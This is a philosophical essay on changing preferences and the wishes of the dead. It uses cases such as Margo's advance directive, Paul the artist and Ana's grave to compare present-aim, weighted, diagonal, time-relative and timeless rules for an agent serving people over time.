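Police: 3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

Conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 71%. With equal weights, the police job scores 6.5 and the conservation job 5. If her present self gets 80% of the weight, the police job scores 4.4 and the conservation job still scores 5. If her present self gets all the weight, the rule is the same as the present-aim theory, and she should choose conservation.

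The weights protect her present values only to a limited extent, as Ben's objection to persuasion protected his. If police training could make her value the job at 100, she should join unless her present self had at least 95/97 (about 98%) of the weight.

The blog post *Choosing for changing selves I* suggests a reason for giving past selves some weight too. If their sacrifices put you where you are today, perhaps you owe it to them to take their values into account. Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but has lost interest in the emotional side of life and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place. But years of music practice are not much use to a physicist, so on this argument she may owe more to the younger self who worked hard at mathematics.

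Averaging can also give different answers depending on how we describe the options. Pettigrew illustrates this with Maura and Noni, who can stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*, which is about either the president or politics in the city. Maura values a film about the president at 3 and one about the city at −5, and is 75% sure that it is about the president. Noni's values are the reverse, and Noni is 75% sure that it is about the city. Each therefore values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. But if we average their utilities for each kind of film separately, we get (3 − 5)/2 = −1 whichever it is, so they should stay at home.

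The same thing can happen between one person's selves, if they have different beliefs, or when an agent adds up the utilities of a whole population. Pettigrew's solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about, and only then take the average. Maura and Noni should stay at home, because going looks good only while each expects a different film.

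### To wed or not to wed

Aneri would be satisfied with either career once she had chosen it. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) discusses a case in which you would be dissatisfied either way. If you marry, you will adopt high ideals about marriage, find that yours falls short, and wish you were unmarried. If you stay unmarried, you will be less demanding and wish you were married. We can represent this with Bykvist's numbers for such cases. The rows are now the two lives you could lead, rather than times within one life.

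| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay unmarried | 8 | 6 |

Going by the preferences you end up with doesn't help, because whichever life you choose, you will then prefer the other. If you don't yet know what you will do, this gives you no basis for a decision. Adding down the columns doesn't help either, since both lives get 6.

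Bykvist again recommends the diagonal. You would dislike your life if you married (−2) and like it if you didn't (6), so you should stay unmarried, even though you would then prefer to have married (8). The 8 doesn't matter because it is how you would feel about marriage if you never married. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) says that when you choose between lives, what counts is how you would feel about each one while leading it.

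A simpler case makes this more convincing. Suppose you could lead either of two lives. In the first you would hate everything and rate both lives −20. In the second you would love everything and rate both lives 20. You would never prefer either life to the other, and each life's two ratings add up to zero, but the second life is obviously better for you.

Bykvist argues against subtracting anything from the unmarried life's 6 for the regret it contains. The 6, he says, already measures your attitude to the whole of that life, including the regret, so subtracting for regret would count it twice.

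The other views give different advice. You are unmarried now, so you presumably have an unmarried person's attitudes and value marrying at 8 and staying unmarried at 6. On the present-aim theory you should marry, even though you would then dislike your life. On Pettigrew's view, marrying is worth 8α − 2(1 − α) = 10α − 2, where α is the weight given to your present self. This is more than the 6 for staying unmarried only if α is over four fifths.

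### Preferences conditional on their own persistence

Knowing how your preferences will change solves the problem if your present preference is conditional on its own persistence, meaning that you want something later only if you still want it then. For example, if you want to be married on that condition, and you know that you won't want it once you are, your present preference gives you no reason to marry.

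Bricker gives the example of someone who orders a huge meal with dessert to follow, not realising that he will be too full to want the dessert. He doesn't prefer a history in which he gets an unwanted dessert to one in which he gets none. Once we describe the histories fully, including what he will want at the time, his earlier and later preferences agree, and bringing him the dessert because he ordered it would satisfy neither.

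Ideals are different. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he becomes dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. Someone who thinks that marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not she will like it. Better information doesn't remove these conflicts, because the earlier and later selves may each know exactly what the other wants and still disagree.

Bricker describes a man who has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. As he finishes it he falls fatally ill, and in his last hours he calmly decides that he doesn't care about fame and would rather not publish. If we had asked him when he was young whether his later, changed self should make this decision, he would probably have said "definitely not!" His old preference was therefore not conditional on his continuing to hold it, and Bricker thinks that prudence requires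 him to take it into account. Bricker also mentions another conception of prudence, which counts only present and future preferences and on which the man should clearly not publish.

Adding other conditions doesn't always remove the conflict. Sarch considers a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed. If he wants the priest only on condition that he isn't asking out of confusion, and he is confused, then sending the priest away frustrates none of his preferences. But Sarch points out that his wish might have no such condition, and then his earlier and present preferences still conflict.

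It is worth asking people whether they want something to happen even if they later stop wanting it. If they say no, we can ignore the preference once it has gone. If they say yes and later change their minds, their earlier and later preferences really do conflict, and we still have to decide which should take priority.

### Margo

Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, often visited Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Dale (2021), in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, recounts that she painted the same picture every day in her art class, flipped through mystery novels, and was always cheerful. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked us to imagine that, before she became ill, she had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, and antibiotics would save her.

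This is a hard case for conditional preferences, because Margo wrote the directive for a time when she might no longer agree with it. A directive that applied only if she still held the same views would have been nearly useless.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asked whether to consider such a patient "as he presently is" or in light of his whole life, and favoured the whole life. He distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life worthwhile. People sometimes sacrifice the first for the second, as when parents give up sleep to raise children or athletes put up with pain to win. Margo's directive expresses her view of what would make her life go well as a whole, and she can no longer form a new view of that kind. Dworkin thought that overriding it would violate her autonomy and also be bad for her, because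 it would give her life an ending she had wanted to avoid.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, we should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten their deaths. According to Dale, one of her reasons is that Margo did not know, when she signed, what her life with dementia would be like. Dale, who sides with Dworkin, replies that people make decisions without knowing the outcome all the time, and that Margo may have known that people with dementia can be happy and still not have wanted to live that way. This seems right if she did know, but if she expected misery, the directive is weaker evidence of what she wanted if she turned out to be happy.

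Dale also attributes to Dresser the argument that Margo has changed so drastically that she is a new person, whom someone else's directive cannot bind. Dworkin thought personal identity survives dementia. Dale adds that children change enormously as they grow up, yet we still regard them as the same people. If Margo is a new person, Bricker's view would not support following the directive either, since he counts only preferences from the same life.

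Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, looks at less dramatic cases, partly because matters of life and death raise so many other questions. In one, Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, has been happily giving the family heirlooms to neighbours and friends. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her, but when her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

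Dresser holds that Ms. Bell's former values have no bearing on her present interests if she can no longer care about them. Dworkin would follow her former values once she had lost her sense of her life as a whole. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska sets a lower threshold for following a person's present outlook, and in her later work holds that this outlook has sole authority as long as the person can still care about things. Ms. Bell plainly cares about making people happy, so Jaworska would be guided by that.

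Franklin-Hall objects that Dworkin and Jaworska don't explain why old values should have no weight for years and then suddenly prevail. He proposes asking, for each value separately, whether the person can still understand what she used to value and why. If Ms. Bell can and still gives the heirlooms away, she has changed her mind and the old value no longer counts. If she can't, she has never revised that value, and it still counts alongside the pleasure she takes in giving.

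This explains why Blandine seems free to give up on music. She remembers what she saw in it and has decided that she wants something else. It is also a reason to still give Margo's directive some weight, if she can no longer understand the ideas that led her to sign it. It doesn't follow that we should withhold the antibiotics, because she also has present interests. Franklin-Hall does not claim to settle such cases.

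### Serving someone as they currently are

An agent told to serve people as they currently are would presumably give Margo the antibiotics. If it acts only on her present preferences, it needs to find one that treatment would satisfy, such as wanting to paint again tomorrow. Hare's requirement also supports treatment, because the directive expressed a now-for-then preference.

On Bricker's view, the agent would be serving only part of Margo's life. A conviction that she held firmly for decades could outweigh a few years of contentment. On Pettigrew's view, the answer depends on how much weight her past selves get. Diagonalism implies that her present life is good for her, but Bykvist treats whole lives separately, which allows the ideal behind the directive to count.

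The instruction is ambiguous even when nobody is ill. Suppose an assistant looks after Fernando's money from age forty until his death. It could carry out all the preferences he has at forty, including the one about his pension, and sign the agreement with the charities. Or it could try to give him, at each time, what he wants for that time, and keep the money free for his retirement. The first approach follows the current row of the matrix, and the second follows the diagonal. The time-relative rule takes the first approach, so it signs the agreement when Fernando is forty and tries to get out of it when he retires. It reverses its plans within a single life, as it did with the graveyard.

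The difference matters more if the agent can influence what someone becomes. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve asks how a state should judge people's welfare when their preferences change. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, Paul gives his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3, because he would hate to lose his love of art. But if he became the banker, he would give that life 1.

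If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker is an improvement, from 0.8 to 1. An agent that judges this way has a reason to steer him into banking, and no reason to help him keep his love of art unless that would leave him more satisfied in the end. If we go by his preferences today, the agent should leave him alone. But suppose he drifts into banking anyway and is delighted with it. An agent following the fixed-date rule would still use his old preferences, so it should try to turn him back into an artist against his will. An agent following the time-relative rule would accept the change once it had happened.

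A compromise between these approaches may combine their drawbacks. Voorhoeve considers weighting each set of preferences by how long Paul has them. If Paul was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, this weighting implies that evening classes in art appreciation would make him better off, even though he now sees no value in them.

Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on preferences can fully respect people's own views of their lives as those views change. He suggests using a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise as important, such as health, leisure and family life. The list would also include whatever helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have. An agent that used this list would follow none of the three rules, and it would give the goods the same weights for everyone. But it would have a reason to help Paul remain an artist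 while he still wants to be one.

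## Whether a wish still counts after its holder has died

If Paul becomes a banker and loses his old love of art, an assistant that ignores that love can cite his current preferences as a reason. But Ana is dead by time 1, so she wants nothing, and nobody else holds her wish for a kept grave. Anyone who thinks her wish should count alongside Ben's and Cleo's preferences has to explain why, and how much weight it should get.

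Rønnow-Rasmussen considers the positions that we should never, always or sometimes treat past preferences on a par with present ones, and finds none of them satisfactory. Treating two preferences on a par means choosing between them by strength alone, so we would satisfy a past preference with a strength of 8 over a conflicting present one with a strength of 3.

### Giving past wishes no weight

One argument that a wish never counts after its holder has died is that nobody can satisfy a past preference. Perhaps satisfaction is a relation between a preference and its object, and a relation can hold only between things that both exist. When the council keeps Ana's grave at time 1, her preference no longer exists, so the council cannot satisfy it.

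Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that, on that view, there would be no real point in having such preferences, yet people do have them and we understand them. Someone may want to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then she is too selfish to want to. If she gives it, she has done what she earlier wanted, and a deathbed wish is no harder to understand. The premise about relations is also doubtful, since a woman can be taller than her late grandmother was.

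A better argument is that only felt satisfaction has value, and Ana can feel none at time 1.

But the same view also excludes many wishes of living people. Suppose Ben is about to emigrate and will never hear of the plot again. On this view, his preference for the playground doesn't count, although he is alive and still has it. The same is true of the father who wants his daughters to be happy, if he has lost touch with them for good. Someone who thinks these wishes matter needs another reason for ignoring Ana's.

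Rabinowicz once suggested a different kind of reason, which Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses. Perhaps a utilitarian's concern for others extends our concern for ourselves. If we care about our own future and not our past, then when we put ourselves in other people's places we will care about their futures, and the dead have none. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that we know how far people are like this, or what would follow for morality if they were. Rabinowicz also admitted that it is hard to say why we shouldn't put ourselves in the place of someone in the past.

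### Tom's house and the empty world

The simplest alternative is to count every satisfied preference in proportion to its strength, no matter when someone held it. Rønnow-Rasmussen tests this on Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling but has recently come to favour it mildly. If only strength matters, Tom should keep the house, frustrating his sister's current preference for the sake of one she no longer has. Most people would probably find this hard to accept.

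Even so, the case doesn't count against Ana's wish, because she never gave it up.

The other test is about the dead themselves. Suppose you must choose which of two worlds will go on existing. In one, people are alive and have the experiences they want. In the other, everyone has died, but what they wanted for the future has come about. For example, their graves are tidy and their paintings hang in galleries. If the wishes of the dead are strong enough in total, an agent that gives them the same weight as those of the living must choose the world where everyone has died, which seems absurd.

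The total would have to be very large, because the people in the first world presumably want to go on living, and the empty world would frustrate that wish. Many of the dead also wanted their descendants to flourish, which they could not do in an empty world. So a realistic sum might never favour the empty world. But far more people have died than are alive now, and the rule sets no limit on the combined weight of their wishes.

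In both cases, a past preference conflicts with something that living people would experience. Rønnow-Rasmussen is less sure what to say when neither preference is for an experience. Suppose Ben will never visit the plot but likes the idea of children having somewhere to play. His preference is then much like Ana's, and it is harder to see why his should take priority just because he is alive.

### Counting some past wishes, or counting them less

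The remaining option is that past preferences sometimes count. We could count some in full and others not at all, or give some of them reduced weight. Either way, we need a principle for deciding which preferences to discount and by how much, because otherwise we are just choosing weights to get the verdicts we like.

We can set aside preferences that people want satisfied only while they still hold them, but Ana's isn't one of these. She wanted her grave to be kept whether or not she went on wanting it.

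We might count past preferences only when satisfying them frustrates no present one. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this conflicts with the philosopher G. E. Moore's view of intrinsic value, on which the value something has in itself can't depend on its circumstances. If keeping Ana's grave is worth 10 when nobody else wants the land, it is still worth 10 when Ben wants it. His preference may outweigh hers, but it can't remove the value of satisfying hers. The proposal also allows even the faintest present preference to override a past one of any strength.

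Rønnow-Rasmussen sketches a solution in which satisfying different preferences has different kinds of value, which we judge case by case. A past wish about a grave might then matter even if a past wish about a house does not. But a utilitarian needs a single quantity to add up, and it is unclear how these different values could provide one.

Bykvist was more optimistic in 2003. He argued that preference utilitarians can avoid the problem without excluding past preferences just because they are past. The diagonal method, which he also defends, does not single out past preferences, since it ignores attitudes to later periods of life as well as to earlier ones. It gives Ana's wish no weight because she is not alive during the period the wish is about. The wish could still affect how well her life went as a whole, like the comatose writer's wish for her book to come out.

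Weighting preferences by their duration would also be neutral between past and present, so it would give no reason to discount the preferences of the dead. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom asks how far the value of satisfying a preference depends on how long someone has it. If longer-held preferences count for more, this could favour Ana, who cared about her grave for thirty years, over Cleo, who has wanted a playground for two years.

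### Changing one's mind and dying

Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, suggests a principle that distinguishes Ana's case from that of Tom's sister. A preference may lose its importance when its holder gives it up, but not when she loses it involuntarily, as she does when she dies. In one of Asker's cases, Alex wants his family to recite Maya Angelou's poem *Still I Rise* at his funeral. After careful thought, he decides that he wants *On Aging* instead, and then he dies. His two preferences were equally strong, and neither was conditional on his continuing to hold it. Surely his family should recite *On Aging*, but if both preferences count, they have no more reason to choose it than *Still I Rise*.

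Asker compares a dead person's wish to a promise. If I promise to display your painting in a gallery no matter what, you can release me by later telling me not to bother, but your death would not release me in the same way.

The philosopher David Boonin has a different explanation. He thinks that frustrating an abandoned preference can make someone's life as a whole go worse, even if it makes the rest of her life go better. This might explain why Tom should sell the house, since his sister has years ahead of her to be pleased about it. But as Asker points out, it doesn't help Alex's family. Alex has no life left, so both of his preferences can matter only to his life as a whole.

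Douglas Portmore raises a difficulty for this principle. If someone keeps switching between two preferences, the one that counts depends on the day he happens to die. Asker replies that we can require a preference to be stable and long-standing. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2025) discusses a harder case, adapted from Richard Brandt. A six-year-old boy wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, even if he no longer wants to by then. Suppose he loses this desire because of a head injury rather than a change of mind. It still seems that we can ignore the desire when he turns fifty, perhaps because a six-year-old's plans for middle age never deserved much weight. The cause of the change seems to matter more for an adult's settled values, such as Ms. Bell's wish to keep the heirlooms in the family.

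Under Asker's principle, Tom may sell, and Ana's wish stays in the sum. The principle doesn't help with the empty world, because the people who died there never changed their minds.

### No subject to benefit or harm

We have asked how much weight Ana's wish should get, but not whether keeping her grave would do her any good. Many people who look after a grave feel they are doing something for the person buried there. If they are wrong, part of the case for counting Ana's wish disappears.

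The classic doubts come from the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because we never exist at the same time as our own deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument in steps, which we can adapt to events after death:

1. Only pleasant or painful experiences are good or bad for someone in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for her only because of the experiences it brings her.
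3. Nothing that happens after her death brings her any experiences.
4. So nothing that happens after her death is good or bad for her.

The second step is too narrow, because an anaesthetic can be good for you by preventing pain. This matters a great deal to whether death is bad, since death can prevent years of happiness. But it makes no difference in the case of Ana's grave, because once she is dead nothing can add to her experiences or prevent any.

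The first step is more controversial. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and laugh at him behind his back but are always polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. If his life is still going badly, then something can be bad for a person without affecting their experience, and the argument fails.

Heathwood sets out another argument, which doesn't depend on any view about experience. It relies only on the principle that someone must exist at the time a harm befalls her. The cause of the harm can come before she exists. A company that dumps toxic waste two years before Jules is born can still harm him, because he will exist when he falls ill. But if Ana's grave falls into ruin after her death, on this principle the ruin doesn't harm her, because she no longer exists to be made worse off.

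### The living person as the subject

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg first tried to answer this in the 1970s by treating a person's interests as the things that others harm. Ana's interest in her grave could outlast her, and neglecting the grave would then harm that interest. He abandoned this idea in 1984 because it seemed to turn each interest into a little person.

He instead adopted a view that George Pitcher defended in the same year, that the person harmed is Ana as she was when alive. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, explains it with Pitcher's example of Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose a genetic condition made William's early death inevitable. Berkeley loved his son, so having a son who was going to die young was a misfortune for him, whether or not he knew. According to Pitcher, if Berkeley had died first,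 he would still have suffered this misfortune while alive, because it would already have been true that his son was going to die young.

If Pitcher is right, Ana can be harmed even if she doesn't exist at time 1. At time 0 she wants her grave kept. If the council is going to clear it away, she is already harmed at time 0, while she is alive, because she will not get what she wants.

Pitcher argues that this does not require causes to work backwards, because an act at time 1 can make something true about time 0 without causing anything to happen then. If the world were destroyed under the president after Ronald Reagan, it would be true during Reagan's term that he was the penultimate president of the United States. In Heathwood's more everyday example, Mia lights a cigarette and announces that it is her last, but smokes another five years later. The second cigarette makes it true that the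 first was not her last. In the same way, clearing away the grave makes Ana's earlier wish a frustrated one. If having a frustrated wish is bad for someone while she has it, then Ana suffered a harm while she was alive.

Hauskeller objects that if it had already been true that Reagan was the second-to-last president, nobody could have prevented it, and that the future would then be fixed when in fact it is open. This seems to confuse what will happen with what must happen. It may be true today that you will have toast tomorrow, even though you could have porridge. Heathwood adds that someone who thinks statements about the future are not yet true or false can say that Ana's wish becomes frustrated only later. That view may have other problems, but it doesn't require backward causation.

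Jenkins (2011), in *Dead and Gone*, goes further and argues that later events only reveal whether someone's desire was already satisfied or frustrated before she died. This keeps the idea that nothing can harm us after death while explaining why later events seem relevant to how our lives went. But the council's decision still makes a difference to Ana, because it determines, and doesn't just reveal, whether her wish was satisfied (if the council keeps the grave) or frustrated (if it clears the plot).

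### A life that is never finished

Hauskeller also objects that on Pitcher's view a life is never complete. Someone writes a masterpiece, and after his death a fire destroys it, so his life seems to have gone badly. Two hundred years later somebody finds a copy and he becomes famous, so it went well after all. A thousand years later everybody has forgotten him, and it went badly again. Pitcher can say that if all this was going to happen, the life had one value throughout, and people later learned more about it. But his view still implies that something in a million years' time could make a life that is already over a worse one to have had.

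Benjamin Kultgen makes a similar point in *Posthumous Repugnancy*. If posthumous harm is possible, someone could have an excellent life and then suffer so many tiny harms after death that her life would not have been worth living. For example, if Ana's life was worth 1,000 and each year of neglect takes away 1, her life falls below zero after 1,001 years. Kultgen thinks it is better to deny that posthumous harm is possible.

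This is a problem for theories of welfare that add up such harms one at a time, but less of a problem if Ana's utility measures her preferences between whole histories. If we set zero at never having lived, endless neglect of her grave could make her utility negative only if she would rather never have lived than have her grave neglected forever, a preference hardly anyone has.

### Whether the date of the harm matters

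Pitcher holds that the harm occurs when the person has the desire. Others hold that it occurs at the time of what the person desires. Heathwood tests the second view on Fabienne, a new baseball fan who learns that the Los Angeles Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series. She wants them to have won, but they lost. On the second view, Fabienne was harmed in 2018, before she cared about baseball. But on Pitcher's view, denying the fifty-year-old the roller coaster ride he wanted at six harms him at six.

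Frugé argues in *Value After Death* that a person can have wellbeing after she dies, so Ana could be worse off at time 1 itself. According to Heathwood, Frugé's version requires giving up the principle that someone must exist at a time to be harmed then. Posthumous events might instead harm people at no particular time, but then it would be odd that a headache so clearly harms someone while they have it.

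The timeless rule adds Ana's utility to the total regardless of when the benefit or harm occurs. The date could matter to someone who cares less about past harms than future ones. In one of Parfit's cases, a patient doesn't know whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday and has forgotten it, or will have one hour of it tomorrow. It seems reasonable for him to hope he had the ten hours. If we should disregard past harms in the same way, Ana's harm at time 0 would be real but would give the council no reason to keep the grave at time 1.

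This would be an interesting defence of leaving out the dead, since it allows that we can harm them. But the patient's hope is about his own pain. Heathwood notes that whether other people should share that hope is debatable, and that a bias towards the future may be less reasonable for frustrated desires than for pain.

### Taylor's rejection of posthumous harm

In *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012), James Stacey Taylor rejects the whole approach, arguing that events after our deaths can neither harm nor benefit us, and that nobody can wrong the dead. Olick (2013), in a review with the same title, explains that Taylor accepts that some truths about the dead depend on later events, but denies that whether someone is worse off can depend on them. In Taylor's view, to harm someone is to make her worse off, so an act after her death could harm her only by affecting her life before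 it.

The two sides therefore disagree about what harm is. Taylor is right that nothing the council does at time 1 can harm Ana if harm must be an effect on a person, but she could be harmed without being affected if merely having a frustrated desire is bad for someone. Taylor supports his side with the theory that only pleasure and pain affect wellbeing, so Nagel's betrayed man is a problem for him too.

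Taylor also tries to explain why we think otherwise. He distinguishes a harm *to* a person, which worsens her experiences, from a harm *for* a person, which thwarts her interests. Clearing away the grave would be a harm for Ana but not to her. Olick wonders whether there is any real difference between the two, since our projects are still ours when they are about other people or the distant future.

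Given this distinction, a preference utilitarian could accept everything Taylor says about wellbeing and still count Ana's wish. She adds up the satisfaction of preferences, and Taylor agrees that events after Ana's death can thwart Ana's interests. But she would then have to explain why it matters to give people what they want when it doesn't benefit them.

Stemplowska's answer in *Duties to the Dead* concerns justice, not the total of satisfied preferences. Each of us has to decide what is valuable, and it would be disrespectful to ignore those decisions when working out what justice requires. So whether people have opportunities to get what they want should matter for justice, even when this doesn't make them better off. Suppose a thief takes the manuscript of a woman's first novel from her publisher. Returning it removes an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, whether or not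 she is still alive. Some opportunities even require death, such as Chopin's opportunity to have his heart buried in Warsaw.

Stemplowska does not conclude that all preferences of the dead have a claim on us. A preference for racist projects has none, and satisfying some others would demand too much of the living. The argument therefore supports giving the preferences of the dead some weight, but not treating every past preference as equal to a present one.

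In *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, Dorsey (2022) also offers a reason that doesn't depend on the dead person's wellbeing, namely our friendship with her. Friendship may well be why Ben should care about Ana's grave, but it is less useful to an agent that gives equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them.

### Choosing what to mean by fulfilment

Katja Grace, a researcher and blogger, thinks the question of whether a wish can really come true after its holder has died is poorly defined. We can define fulfilment to require that the holder be alive at the time, or not to require it, and both definitions are consistent. We have to choose between them by asking what we want the concept for.

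One consideration she offers to help us choose is an analogy with space. You can want there to be milk in the fridge before you open the door, and you can want your brother to be alive when he is somewhere else. If a preference can be fulfilled in a place where you are not, perhaps it can also be fulfilled at a time when you are not. Someone could object that you only want to find the milk and to hear from your brother. But that would mean you don't mind what happens to people you love when they are out of your sight, as long as you never learn of it.

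Requiring the person to be alive also makes the importance of a wish depend on where a person begins and ends, which is unclear. If you count as the same person for as long as your memories and personality continue, the boundary is blurred, and people disagree about which features matter.

Grace also mentions that in trade, people benefit from being willing to deal with more of other people's preferences. But she treats this as separate from the question of which preferences we want to care about.

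Her point about purpose fits the disagreement over Ana quite well. A doctor who wants to know how contented her patients are does not need a concept of fulfilment that applies to the dead. If someone became a preference utilitarian because she thinks people should get what they want, including things they will never see, she has less reason to stop counting their wishes when they die. If she became one because she thinks people's lives should go well, she first has to decide whether Pitcher or Taylor is right.

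### What happens to Ana's 10

Ana's utility is defined over whole histories, which include what happens to her grave. Satisfying her wish after her death therefore adds to her utility, so the timeless rule counts it. To leave the wish out, we would have to replace her utility with something narrower, such as felt satisfaction.

The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed another restriction, for theories of self-interest. It counts a desire only if what you want could not happen at a time when you didn't exist. This excludes Ana's wish for a kept grave, but it also excludes the father's wish for his daughters' happiness, since they could be happy without him. That may be reasonable as an account of the father's own interest, but a preference utilitarian who wants to count his wish needs a less restrictive rule.

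In the original example, the playground wins under the timeless rule whether or not Ana's wish counts. Now suppose her wish has a strength of 12 and the other numbers stay the same.

| Weight of Ana's wish | Graveyard | Playground | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16 | 15 | Graveyard |
| Half | 10 | 15 | Playground |
| None | 4 | 15 | Playground |

The graveyard has the higher total only if Ana's wish gets more than eleven twelfths of its full weight. The last row also assumes that Ben's and Cleo's numbers don't change. But if we exclude Ana's wish because only felt satisfaction counts, their numbers must also measure the satisfaction they will feel.

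If the agent discounts the wishes of the dead, it must apply the discount from time 0, while the people who hold those wishes are still alive. Suppose Ana's wish gets full weight while she is alive and half weight after she dies. The agent then plans a graveyard at time 0 but builds a playground at time 1, and the timeless rule loses the stability that was a large part of the case for it.

The time-relative rule also depends on whether satisfying a wish after its holder's death has value. With the original numbers, the agent planned a graveyard at time 0 only because it counted Ana's 10. If satisfying her wish after she dies has no value, even when judged while she is still alive, the playground wins by 6 to 4 at time 0. It also wins at time 1, so the agent never changes its plan.

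## Burial wishes and wills under a rule that counts only the living

An agent following the time-relative rule gives Ana's wish for a kept grave its full weight of 10 until she dies, then gives it no weight of its own, even though she hasn't changed her mind and nobody has learned anything new about the plot. This is especially awkward for a burial wish, because nobody can carry one out until the person who made it is dead. The agent can plan for Ana's grave while she is alive, but once there is a grave to keep, her wish no longer gives the agent a reason to keep it.

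Some people think this is right. Nanani, a commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, asked what purpose there could be in considering people who are not around, since the dead have no say in what happens now and we cannot find out what they would prefer. But people often write down their burial wishes, and a signed note from Ana is better evidence than the agent has about most of the living people it counts. She has no say, but neither does a prisoner whom nobody consults, and the time-relative rule counts his preferences in full.

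Bostrom also objects to giving desires less weight because they are in the past. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. If a trustee decides about the grave while on a spaceship far from Earth, whether Ana has already died may depend on the ship's speed. The trustee could then escape an obligation to her by accelerating. The effect is far too small to matter for a town council, but if a change of speed can move the line between the living and the dead, it is harder to treat that line as morally basic.

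### What the living can supply

Once Ana is dead, her preferences no longer count, and the playground scores 15 points to the graveyard's 4. Her grave would be kept only if the preferences of other living people added more than 11 points to the graveyard's score.

Her brother's preference alone might be enough to save the grave. If he wants it kept with a strength of 12, and has no other preference about the plot, the graveyard wins by 16 to 15. Mourners often care this much. Conway and Stannard (2011), in *The Honours of Hades*, describe how a funeral structures the days after a death, gives grief an outlet and helps people accept that someone has gone. But an agent that acts for the brother's sake will do what he wants, which may not be what Ana wanted. Conway and Stannard recount a case from Omagh, Northern Ireland, where seven members of a family died in a house fire in 2007 and suspicion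 fell on the father. His partner's parents refused to let her and the children share his grave. Few people would want to overrule them, but the time-relative rule gives relatives' preferences the same weight whatever the dead person had asked for.

Other living people may also want us to respect the wishes of the dead. A reader called Mike H asked whether we should respect that preference, in a comment on *After the Nightmare*, a 2012 post by the economist Steven Landsburg on The Big Questions. Someone like Ben may want people to follow the instructions for his own funeral, or he may want them to follow everyone's, including Ana's. The legal scholar Smolensky, in *Rights of the Dead* (2009), suggests that the more general wish is common, and that people have an innate desire to honour the dead even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

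Ben's wish about his own funeral gives a reason to keep Ana's grave only if clearing it would make his wish less likely to be followed, which it may well do. Suppose a thousand residents each care about their own funeral instructions with a strength of 10, and clearing Ana's grave would raise each resident's chance of having those instructions ignored by one percentage point. The expected loss is 1,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 100, far more than the 11 points at stake on the plot. A commenter on Austin Chen's *What We Owe the Past* similarly suggests that a norm of respecting past people's preferences could lead future people to respect ours.

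When people can trust that their wishes will be honoured after they die, they also have more choices while they are alive. *Respect, agency, and posthumous wishes* (2023) compares two societies. In one, the wishes of the dead have no moral or legal standing, so people must use what they own or risk losing it. In the other, people can save things for their children and expect the children to get them.

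Three cases test the limits of these reasons. In the first, the agent clears the grave and nobody ever finds out. In the second, Ana has no surviving friends or family. In the third, the people alive are the last members of their society.

| What living people want | Secret breach | No survivors | Society about to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's grave kept, for her mourners' own reasons | Counts | No such preference | Counts while a mourner is alive |
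| The dead treated as they asked | Counts | Counts | Counts while anyone wants it |
| Their own funerals respected | No reason to keep Ana's grave | Counts if others learn of the breach | Little or no reason |

A secret breach removes only one of the indirect reasons, the effect on the practice, since an act that nobody discovers can't weaken anyone's trust. Clearing the plot still frustrates the brother's wish, even if he never visits it, because satisfaction in the logician's sense depends on whether what he wants is the case, not on what he feels.

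Bostrom describes a case in which Simbad the Sailor always wanted a burial at sea but, in the last week of his life, competently decided that he would rather lie in the churchyard beside his wife. He told only you, you promised nothing, and you are now arranging his funeral. Under the time-relative rule, neither wish has any weight of its own, so if nobody alive cares, you may do whatever is cheapest. Bostrom's view that longer-held desires count for more seems to favour the sea, but he thinks other considerations usually favour the churchyard. For instance, the later wish may be better informed, or it may show that what Simbad wanted all along was a fitting end to his life. Bostrom also suggests that your job may be to act as Simbad's executor and bring his interrupted agency to a respectful close, rather than to maximise the satisfaction of all his desires. An agent following the time-relative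 rule can take this last reason into account only if some living person cares about it.

A known end date can undermine the practice well before it arrives. Suppose everyone knows that a town will have only three more generations. In the last one, nobody will have successors to carry out their wishes, so keeping old graves reassures nobody and the agent may as well clear them. The second generation can foresee this, so keeping earlier graves doesn't reassure them either, and the same reasoning applies to the first. If nobody knows when the town will end, trust can survive, because there will probably be another generation to reassure.

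### Promises to people who will be dead

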